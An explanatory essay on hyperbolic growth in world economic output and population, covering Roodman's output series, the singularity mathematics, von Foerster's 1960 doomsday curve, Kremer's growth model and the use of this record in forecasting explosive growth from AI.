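# Hyperbolic growth in world economic output as a basis for forecasting transformative AI

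## What hyperbolic growth is and how world output has grown

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services that the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, and it tended to grow faster as it became larger. Mathematicians call the simplest version of this pattern hyperbolic growth. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, and several fits to world output put that date around the middle of this century. Some forecasters see this record as a reason to think that artificial intelligence could speed up economic growth as much as farming and industry once did.

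The output figures come from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he used 4 million people at $400 each, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. All amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in purchasing power between countries. The ancient figures are rough, and researchers dispute how reliable they are. The growth rates and doubling times below are calculated from the output column, and each row covers the period since the previous row.

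| Year | Population (millions) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 1.6 | | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 2.02 | 0.005% | 14,900 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 22.2 | 0.06% | 1,160 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 78.4 | 0.13% | 550 |
| 1000 | 265 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,630 |
| 1500 | 438 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1700 | 603 | 397 | 0.19% | 370 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 741 | 0.5% | 133 |
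| 1913 | 1,793 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1973 | 3,923 | 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 |

World output doubled almost nine times in the 11,800 years before 1820, and more than six times in the two centuries after. Nearly all of the growth up to 1820 came from population, which rose 260-fold while income per person rose from $400 to $712. Since then, income per person has risen more than thirteenfold and population about sevenfold.

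Growth clearly accelerated over the whole span, but unevenly. It was about a third as fast in the first millennium CE as in the millennium before, and it has been slower in both intervals since 1973 than during the postwar boom. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in Roodman's series first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. (On the averages in the table, it passes 3% only after 1950.) The first tenfold rise in the growth rate therefore took thousands of years, and the second took a few hundred. Naively extending that sequence gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades.

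### One equation for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Write y for output and g for its growth rate, the proportional increase per year. The equation that runs through this literature is

g = s·y^B

where s is a constant that sets the overall pace. B is the scale exponent: it measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Since g is the yearly increase divided by y, the increase itself (dy/dt, in the notation of calculus) equals s·y^(1+B).

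If B is −1, output increases by the same amount, s, every year, and growth is linear. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every size, and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If B is above 0, a larger economy has a higher growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic. Each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles if B is 1 and rises by about 41% if B is 0.5. Using an older output series by the economist Bradford DeLong, the research group AI Impacts reported in *Historical economic growth trends* that a doubling of the world economy multiplied its yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55.

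To see where the infinity comes from, gather the terms in y on one side of the equation and integrate. With y₀ for output today and t for years from now, the result is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

When B is positive, the right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero after a finite time. The left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of y, so it can approach zero only if y grows without limit. The date at which this happens is the finite-time singularity. In the simplest case, B = 1, the reciprocal of output, 1/y, falls in a straight line to zero. Under exponential growth, the logarithm of output rises in a straight line, so output is finite at every date and there is no singularity.

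Any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman thinks critics have sometimes missed this. Commenting on Ben Garfinkel's forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he objected that the essay mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), when what matters is whether B exceeds zero. Growth with a B of 0.55 also ends in a singularity, but later than with a B of 1.

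However, a rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) treats the general case, in which the yearly increase in output y is any function f(y). Each small increase dy takes a time of dy/f(y), and a singularity exists only if these times, from today's output up to infinity, add up to a finite sum. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output instead of a power of it, growth is still superexponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising, but the sum diverges. Output then follows a double exponential and never becomes infinite. This form would fit the table badly, since it would put growth in 1 CE at more than a third of today's rate, but it shows how much the prediction of a singularity depends on choosing a power law.

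### How many years away the singularity lies

Setting the right-hand side of the solution to zero gives a waiting time of 1/(B·s·y₀^B). The product s·y₀^B is just today's growth rate, so

years to the singularity = 1/(B·g)

The formula no longer includes the size of the economy or the constant s. If growth is now 3% a year and B = 0.5, the singularity is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years away. With B = 1, it is about 33 years away. The 3% rate is close to the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund forecast for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). AI Impacts' extrapolation, in which an economy growing at 1% a year diverges after about 200 years, is the same calculation with B = 0.5.

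Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. If B is 1 and growth starts at 3% a year, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the next 4.2, and all of them together take 33.3 years. If B is 0.5, the doublings shorten more slowly. The first three take 19.5, 13.8 and 9.8 years, and the total is 67. Growth reaches 30% a year only when nine tenths of the time has passed, which is after 30 years if B is 1 and 60 if B is 0.5. By then output has grown tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

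The rule uses the economy's actual growth rate, which can differ from a fitted curve's growth rate at the same date. Roodman's median date for the singularity is 2047, 28 years after 2019. With a B of 0.55, the rule implies that a singularity 28 years away requires current growth of about 6.5% a year, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. Starting from 3.7%, the same B puts the singularity around 2068. Much of the reason Roodman's date is so close is therefore that the fitted curve's growth rate for 2019 is higher than the economy's actual rate.

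Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He compares the hyperbola to an exponential that later turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve, since it may hold for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of sizes. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an approaching change of regime.

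Roodman found that the equation leaves out several features of the real world. Investment and invention come in steps that take time to spread, people can change how they divide output between consumption and investment, and the energy reaching the earth is limited. When the first of these is included, output no longer becomes infinite but still becomes, in his words, "stupendously big". Natural limits could matter more. When Roodman simulated an economy that wears down its natural resources as it grows, output shot up and then fell to zero.

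### The plot on which a hyperbola is a straight line

The best-known graph in this debate comes from Roodman's plain-language essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). On ordinary axes, the output series looks nearly flat and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up is a tenfold increase, exponential growth would be a straight line, but the data bend well away from it. Roodman then changes the horizontal axis too, to show the logarithm of the number of years remaining before 2047, so the points 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date are equally far apart.

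On these axes a hyperbola is straight. If T is the date of the singularity, the solution above can be rewritten as

log y = constant − (1/B)·log(T − t)

and the slope of the line gives B. The output series follows such a line closely, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become what Roodman calls "gentle ripples". The line never arrives at 2047, because the axis has no place for zero years remaining. Each tenfold cut in the time left multiplies output by about sixty: $500 trillion ten years before the date, about $30 quadrillion one year before.

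The plot is striking but less conclusive than it looks, because someone has to choose T before drawing it. Moving T from 2047 to 2100 would barely shift the earliest point, from 12,046 years before the date to 12,099, but would almost triple the distance of the 2019 point, from 28 years to 81. Changing T therefore moves the last two centuries, when output rose roughly a hundredfold, sideways on the plot while leaving antiquity almost in place. If T is the value that makes the points line up best, some of the straightness results from that choice. An ordinary regression line fitted afterwards treats T as known and so ignores the uncertainty about it. Roodman suspects that the first such fit, to world population in 1960, worked this way. He estimated 2047 with a separate statistical model that gave a margin of error, which is better practice, though the model used the same data that the plot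 displays.

The logarithmic axes also make the fit look closer. The series spans almost five powers of ten, so an error by a factor of two takes up only about a fifteenth of the graph's height. In his comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman warns that any curve will "fit" if one adds an error term and assumes nothing about how the errors behave. A long run of errors on the same side of the curve is evidence that the curve is wrong, even if each error looks small.

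Other estimates of the singularity date vary widely. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, fixed B at 1 by fitting a straight line to the reciprocal of Maddison's output figures. The fitted curve had its singularity in 1972, but output had begun to depart from the curve around 1955. By the rule, growth on that curve was 1/17, or about 6% a year, in 1955 and about twice that by 1964. AI Impacts found that the date also depends on which centuries are used for the extrapolation. Data from 1 to 500 CE gave divergence somewhere between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 CE gave about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 gave the late twentieth century. The finding that growth tends to rise with the size of the economy is more robust than any of these dates.

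### From the curve to forecasts about AI

Forecasters who apply the growth record to AI mostly ask about fast growth rather than the singularity. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate and enough to double the world economy in under three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition that requires output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a catastrophe does not count. Davidson similarly defines transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year, a definition taken from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy.

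Extrapolating from the long series is what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an outside view, a forecast based on the statistical record of similar cases rather than the particulars of the present one. An inside view starts from those particulars. For this century, it implies that world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman does not want the outside view to overrule the inside one. He also cautions against relying on the labels, since a rival model built from several exponentials could equally be called an outside view. Davidson would give the recent, better-measured trend more weight for the near future and the long trend more weight further out.

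The argument connecting hyperbolic growth to AI rests on a feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once, so a larger population gained from every discovery within reach. This loop could make the growth rate rise as the economy got larger. Davidson dates its breakdown to about 1880, when richer societies began to have fewer children and extra output stopped leading to more people. Growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI systems that could do the work of people would restore the loop, because output can buy more of them and they could produce more ideas. On this argument, the old acceleration is evidence of how the complete loop affects growth, and steady growth since 1900 is what one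 would expect when extra output no longer increases the population. Davidson attaches the demanding condition that the systems must substitute very effectively for human labour both in producing goods and in research.

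## From a population curve to a theory of growth, 1960 to 1993

Researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population long before comparable figures for output existed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, found that two thousand years of population estimates lay close to a curve with a B of almost exactly 1, though they had only a loose argument for why. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same law from economic assumptions. Roodman's model of world output builds on that derivation.

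### The curve of 1960

Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, started with simpler populations than ours. With unlimited food and no predators, individuals reproduce and die at fixed average rates, so the population grows exponentially. In a confined space they compete, and the growth rate falls as the population rises. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes follow this pattern, and their populations level off.

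The engineers argued that people can escape it because they communicate. People who communicate can form coalitions, and a population with close enough links is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play that game better, in which case the growth rate would rise with population. The engineers cited the growth of cities and of mass communication in support, but they did not measure whether communication had lowered death rates or raised birth rates anywhere, so the argument gave them little more than a reason to try the equation.

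Roodman points out that hyperbolic growth assumes a lot about contact between people. Exponential growth doesn't depend on contact, since two islands whose populations each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% combined. But under a hyperbolic law with a B of 1, if a sea divides a population into two equal halves, each half grows at only half the rate the whole did. Kremer's regional test, described below, uses almost exactly this situation.

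The equation that von Foerster and colleagues fitted was

growth rate of N = a·N^(1/k)

where N is population and a and k are constants, so 1/k is the scale exponent B. They found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and discarded any that seemed to be copies of others. Least squares gave a k of 0.990, give or take 0.009, which makes B about 1.01. The singularity fell at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the decimal is what allowed them to name Friday, 13 November 2026 in the title. The fitted curve is easy to use by hand. Population in any year is 179 billion divided by the number of years left, raised to the power 0.99, and it doubles whenever about half of the remaining time has passed.

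The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was only 7%, but the fit depends heavily on which ancient estimates one uses. The formula gives about 95 million people for 1 CE, more than 40% below the 168 million in Roodman's series, and 187 million for the year 1000, almost 30% below Roodman's 265 million.

The engineers also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the formula after seeing data up to 1958, which none of these rulers had. Fitting the curve only to old data is a fairer check. In *A world population growth model*, Taagepera (2013) reports that a nearly hyperbolic curve fits the 1,500 years up to 1900 and reaches infinity around 2000. So the data from before the twentieth century pointed to a date near the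 one in the engineers' title, but not to within ten years.

Edward Deevey published a much longer population series in *Scientific American* the same autumn. It began with 125,000 people a million years ago, and von Foerster's formula, extended that far back, gives about 200,000. The match is worse around the invention of farming. Deevey estimated 5.3 million people in 8000 BCE and 86.5 million in 4000 BCE, while the formula gives roughly 20 million and 32 million. He plotted the series on log-log axes as a rising line with three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry. Researchers have long disagreed about whether those waves are fluctuations around one curve or separate periods of growth.

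Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would do so for three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." They recommended families of slightly more than two children. Kremer took the date as a joke, and population diverged from their curve within a few years of publication.

### Why more people would produce more ideas

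The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a better mechanism that same year in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (Kuznets 1960). He supposed that a fixed share of any population, say 0.05%, are geniuses, and that larger shares are talented or unusually able. If newcomers receive the same education and equipment as everyone else, doubling the population doubles the number of people in each group. Kuznets expected discoveries to more than double, because advances in chemistry help physics and both help physiology, and because creative people do better work near one another.

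Kuznets called the argument "clearly venturesome". It implies, for instance, that training a smaller population more intensively could not make up for its size. He had also found no sign in modern records that differences in population growth explained why incomes grew faster in some countries than in others. This weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because knowledge crosses borders, as he also noted. A country can grow by using discoveries made elsewhere, so the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach it.

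The number of people matters in this way only if ideas, unlike ordinary goods, are non-rival. When a village doubles in size, each family has half as much land, but a better plough design is as useful to each family as before. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) made this distinction precise by defining a good as rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Unlike a design for a machine, the ability to add is rival, because it belongs to a particular person who can only be in one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

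Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote 2 trillion, evidently thinking of bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without any new design work. If the firm had also doubled the design effort and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes, three times the original output from twice the inputs. Economists call this increasing returns, and it allows a larger economy to grow faster than a smaller one.

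Headcount may not be the right measure of size. In Romer's model, growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning education and training, and a populous country with too little of it may not grow at all. Kremer still used population, arguing that schooling, institutions and other influences on inventiveness vary a great deal between countries and centuries but should average out over millennia, as long as they are independent of population.

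The demographer Ronald Lee had already built a model in 1988 in which technology and population each raise the other. According to Roodman, Lee's equations produce double-exponential growth, and so no singularity. Kremer's model does have a singularity, although the economic story is nearly the same. Lee also relied on Ester Boserup's idea that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer doubted this because rising incomes should then have weakened the pressure to invent, but incomes and invention rose together.

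### Kremer's model

Let A stand for the level of technology and N for population. The amount of land is fixed, so it can be left out of the formula. Output is

y = A·N^(1−σ)

where σ is land's share of output, roughly what landowners would earn in rent. Kremer regarded one third as a generous estimate for a poor farming economy, since landlords who took rent as part of the crop usually got less than half. With σ at one third, doubling the number of people on the same land raises output by 59%, and income per person falls by about a fifth.

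Income per person is output divided by population, or A·N^(−σ). Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows when income is above a subsistence level, m, and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts immediately, income always equals m, and rearranging gives

N^σ = A/m

Better technology therefore supports more people but leaves each as poor as before. If σ is one third, doubling A eventually multiplies population by eight. Population grows 1/σ times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this example.

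Next comes the supply of ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and if each invention improves technology by a given percentage, then

growth rate of A = c·N

where c is research productivity per person. Dividing by σ to turn technology growth into population growth gives

growth rate of N = (c/σ)·N

This is von Foerster's curve with B exactly 1. Output follows the same law because it equals m times population as long as income stays at subsistence.

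Kremer had two replies to the objection that populous countries such as China and India were not the technological leaders of the twentieth century. First, the model applies to everyone who can eventually learn from one another, so Belgium can be rich without having invented much of what it uses. Second, research productivity may rise with income. A sudden increase in population, which lowers income, could then reduce the number of inventions, though with σ at one third this requires productivity to rise faster than the cube of income. This effect does not matter over the long run, because in the model population grows only when better technology can support more people at an unchanged income.

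The assumption that population adjusts immediately cannot hold forever. Technology improves faster as population grows, but people can only have children so fast, so at some point population must lag behind and income rise above subsistence. Kremer's fuller model includes this lag and the observation that families become smaller once incomes are high enough. In it, population growth eventually peaks and declines, whereas in the simple version it goes to infinity.

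### The condition on land's share

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always raise technology by the same percentage a year. The economist Charles Jones had argued in 1992 that this was arbitrary, and Kremer adopted a more general equation:

growth rate of A = c·N^λ·A^(−β)

Here λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of potential inventors less than doubles the flow of ideas, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. If λ is above 1, the flow more than doubles because inventors help one another, as Kuznets thought. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0.

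Technology still equals m·N^σ under the subsistence assumption. Putting that into the equation and dividing by σ gives

growth rate of N = (a constant)·N^(λ − σβ)

so B = λ − σβ. If β is positive, growth is hyperbolic only when

λ/β > σ

In words, the growth rate rises only if the returns ratio exceeds land's share of output. Doubling the population multiplies research effort by 2^λ. But technology must already have risen by a factor of 2^σ to feed the extra people, which makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^(σβ). Growth therefore speeds up only if 2^λ is larger than 2^(σβ). A small land share helps because a modest improvement in technology can then support many more people.

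| Case | λ | β | σ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 0 | any | 1 |
| Each idea adds a fixed amount to technology | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a small land share | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Kremer's estimate from modern growth | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A recent US estimate of β | 1 | 3.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 |

Growth can thus be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find. In the second row, technology would grow ever more slowly if population were constant, but population does not stay constant, and B is still two thirds.

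Population data alone cannot separate λ from β, because many pairs give the same B. For example, if λ is 0, population has no effect on technological growth, but B still equals 1 when β is −3 and σ is one third. In that case, each idea makes the next much easier to find, and technology accelerates by itself. Kremer ruled this out with modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with β at −3 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. More generally, any negative β implies that technological growth keeps speeding up, and growth in income per person had not sped up that way in the twentieth century. If β is zero or more and B is about 1, then λ must be about 1 or higher.

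At Robert Lucas's suggestion, Kremer also worked out specific values. He supposed that technology in advanced economies grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, which is a steady state only if λ/β equals 2. Combined with a historical B of 1 and a land share of one third, this gives the λ of 1.2 and β of 0.6 in the table. The returns ratio is then six times land's share, and the condition holds easily.

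The last row uses an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited by Roodman, that puts β at 3.1 for the United States since 1930, with λ taken as 1. The returns ratio is then 0.32, just under one third, and hyperbolic growth disappears. With a land share of 0.1, B would be 0.69 and hyperbolic growth would return. The two estimates of β differ so much largely because Kremer measured research effort by total population, while Bloom and colleagues used research spending adjusted for wages, which has grown much faster. It is unclear whether a figure from modern laboratories applies to farmers improving ploughs. Still, the condition is a real restriction, because plausible values can fall on either side of it.

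### The regressions on world population

Kremer divided the period from a million years ago to 1990 into 37 intervals and compared the average population growth rate in each with the population at its start. The figures before 10,000 BCE came from Deevey, most of those up to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most of the rest from the United Nations. If technology advanced independently of population, larger populations would not grow faster, and a line fitted to a plot of growth rate against population would be flat. Kremer's simple model predicts a line that rises from zero.

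The line does rise from about zero. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimate was 0.54 using only data after 200 BCE, about 0.5 using Deevey's own series or one by Colin Clark, and 0.82 using John Durand's, which has only five intervals.

These regressions assume that B is 1. Kremer then let B vary, giving long intervals more weight because chance events average out over them, and estimated it at 1.03 (standard error 0.08). Leaving out the 1970s and 1980s, when fertility was already falling, raised the estimate to 1.22 (standard error 0.11). With equal weights, B was 0.91 in one of the two samples and 1.43 in the other. Kremer advised taking all four estimates "with a grain of salt", since quite different values of B fitted almost equally well. The evidence that B is above zero is much stronger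 than the evidence that it is 1.

Random errors in the ancient figures can count against the model. If an estimate is too low by chance, growth over the following interval looks too high, so small populations appear to grow fast, when the model predicts that they grow slowly. A bias shared by all the estimates would be worse, such as if the compilers had expected steady acceleration and filled the gaps to match. Kremer thought this unlikely, because McEvedy and Jones described population as jumping after great inventions and then levelling off. Later critics rejected the early figures altogether.

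A more basic limitation is that the result depends mostly on recent centuries. Before 1500, population growth never reached 0.2% a year in any interval of the series, so in an unweighted regression the early points hold the line near zero and the later ones determine its slope. Kremer therefore re-estimated the relationship as he added the data step by step from the beginning. In the unweighted version, the relationship was statistically significant by 4000 BCE, faded in the second century CE as the Roman Empire declined, returned in 1000, and faded again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. In the weighted version, it stayed significant from 4000 BCE onwards. Long-run averages also show growth rising before the modern era, from below 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BCE to 0.037% from then until 1 CE and 0.073% from 1 to 1600.

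The standard errors are less reliable than the averages. Kremer added one random error to the growth of each interval. But in a hyperbolic system, a plague early in an interval also slows growth during the rest of it, because fewer people remain to have ideas. Roodman showed that an error term that is right for five-year intervals is therefore wrong for ten-year ones, so the method is inconsistent when intervals differ in length.

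Even perfect data could not establish what caused the acceleration, because there has been only one world history, and population, knowledge, trade and cities grew together over most of it. Kremer conceded that a suitably chosen exponential function of the calendar year could replace population in the regressions. He saw little reason to prefer it to a variable chosen in advance on theoretical grounds. This is a fair argument about plausibility, but it does not test whether population caused the acceleration.

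### Regions that the sea cut off

To separate the effect of population from that of time, Kremer needed to compare isolated regions over the same period. Around 10,000 BCE, as the last ice age ended, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. For most of the next 11,500 years, these regions had almost no contact. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

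The last column of the table shows the densities that Kremer's simple model predicts for 1500. The model assumes the same starting density and land quality everywhere, and Kremer chose its one free constant to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
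| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Tasmania came next. Its people had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the probability of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions with surviving populations and 1 in 120 for all five.

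This is better evidence than the regressions for one specific claim, that isolation from other people slows technological progress. All five regions developed over the same period, so a general acceleration over time cannot explain the differences between them. But there are only five cases, and a larger landmass has more species worth domesticating and a wider range of climates as well as more people. Kremer mentioned differences in land quality and in the dates of separation, and the comparison cannot control for either.

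The numerical predictions are less successful than the ranking. The model puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the actual figure. The constant that reproduces the Old World's density is more than six times the one from the regressions. This larger constant implies that the Old World's population was growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and, by the 1/(B·g) rule, would have become infinite about 73 years later. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer acknowledged the gap between the two constants and showed that assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would raise the predicted density of the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre. The regional test therefore supports a positive λ but provides very little evidence on whether B is 1 or 0.5.

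### From population to output

Later researchers extended the curve to output, where B is lower. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, Korotayev fitted a curve to Angus Maddison's figures for 1 to 1973 CE, with output inversely proportional to the square of the years left before the singularity. The fit put the singularity on 23 July 2005 and corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55.

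In Korotayev's explanation, if the surplus each person produces beyond subsistence rises in proportion to population, the total surplus rises with the square of population. Once surplus makes up most of output, output grows twice as fast as population. Population's growth rate is proportional to its size, and therefore to the square root of output, so B is 0.5 for output even though it is 1 for population. Roodman's figures suggest that this squared relationship blends two periods. From 1 CE to 1820, population rose sixfold and output only ninefold, much as Kremer's subsistence assumption requires. From 1820 to 1973, population rose not quite fourfold and output almost 22-fold, which is more than the square of the population increase.

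Korotayev also answered historians' complaint that all these models treat the world as one population, even though the inhabitants of Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari were plainly not sharing ideas in 1000 CE. He argued that most people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa, where crops, wheels and ironworking spread over centuries, and that the isolated groups were too small to affect the world total. This makes a single curve for the world more reasonable, but it also means that the connected population grew partly by absorbing new regions, which Kremer's equations leave out.

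The physicist Sergei Kapitza changed the formula so that it no longer reached infinity. He added a constant of about 45 years, roughly a human lifespan, to the part of the equation that would otherwise shrink to zero, so that the yearly increase in population peaks and then declines. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, credits this change with capturing the peak but finds that it does not clearly explain why the peak occurs.

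Golosovsky compares the models and identifies a limit that applies to all those based on births. Population follows a hyperbola only while technology raises the number of people the earth can support more slowly than people can reproduce. Once technology raises that number faster, population growth is limited by how fast people can reproduce and becomes exponential. A feedback loop that depends on human births therefore has a maximum speed, and population would have left the hyperbola before 2026 even if families had stayed large.

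## Why population left the curve after the 1960s

Von Foerster's formula for world population reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. Population had left the formula's curve decades earlier. Accounts of when this happened range from the 1960s to the 1990s, mostly because the growth rate peaked about thirty years before population fell below the curve.

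World population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year, according to the United Nations' 2024 estimates, reported in Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Older series often give a peak of 2.1% in 1968. The rate had fallen below 1% by 2020, and UN projections put it at 0.83% for 2026 (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026).

The table compares the 1960 formula with UN estimates for the middle of each year. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the previous row.

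| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 36% | 0.9% |

In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula required and rose above the predicted level. Its growth rate dropped below the formula's during the 1970s, but population stayed above the predicted level for about two more decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still above that level in 1994. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern said the formula began to fail in 1993.

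The engineers did not expect infinitely many people, and the date their equation gave, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he thought social, biological or ecological limits would eventually hold population down. He wanted people to limit population themselves before the planet's limits did so. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, although the 1960 paper recommended small families.

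The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than its projection a decade earlier. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

### A re-fit with a break around 1700

With 65 more years of data and better estimates of the distant past, the physicist Victor Yakovenko found that no single hyperbola covers the whole record. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with the equation

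growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

where T and C are constants. The first term is the same at every size, which by itself gives exponential growth. The second is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's formula. A small population therefore grows almost exponentially, and a large one almost hyperbolically with a B of 1.

For the period before 1700, Yakovenko found a T of 2,800 years, so population at first grew by about 0.04% a year and took almost two thousand years to double. The two terms become equal only around 1191, when the curve passes 390 million people. The effective scale exponent is 0.5 at that point and much lower in antiquity. If population had stayed on this curve, it would now be about 0.8 billion, and the singularity would come in 3130.

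Around 1693, population moved onto a much steeper curve. C fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, so a population of a given size added roughly four times as many people each year. From about 1800 this second curve is close to a pure hyperbola, with a singularity in 2030. That is near the date predicted in 1960, but the agreement depends entirely on data from the last three centuries. The same equation fitted in 1700 would have put the singularity more than 1,400 years later.

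Yakovenko argues that fossil fuels caused the switch, citing the rise of atmospheric carbon dioxide in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that rise steeply over the same three centuries will be correlated, and a larger population burns more fuel whether or not fuel caused its growth.

To find out when hyperbolic growth ended, Yakovenko plotted 1/N, where N is world population. Under hyperbolic growth, 1/N falls in a straight line to zero. The data follow that line until about 2000 and then bend above it. To fit them, he replaced x, the number of years left before 2030, with √(x² + 32²) in the curve's denominator. The added term makes almost no difference centuries before 2030, but near that date it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The modified curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then falls exactly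 as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

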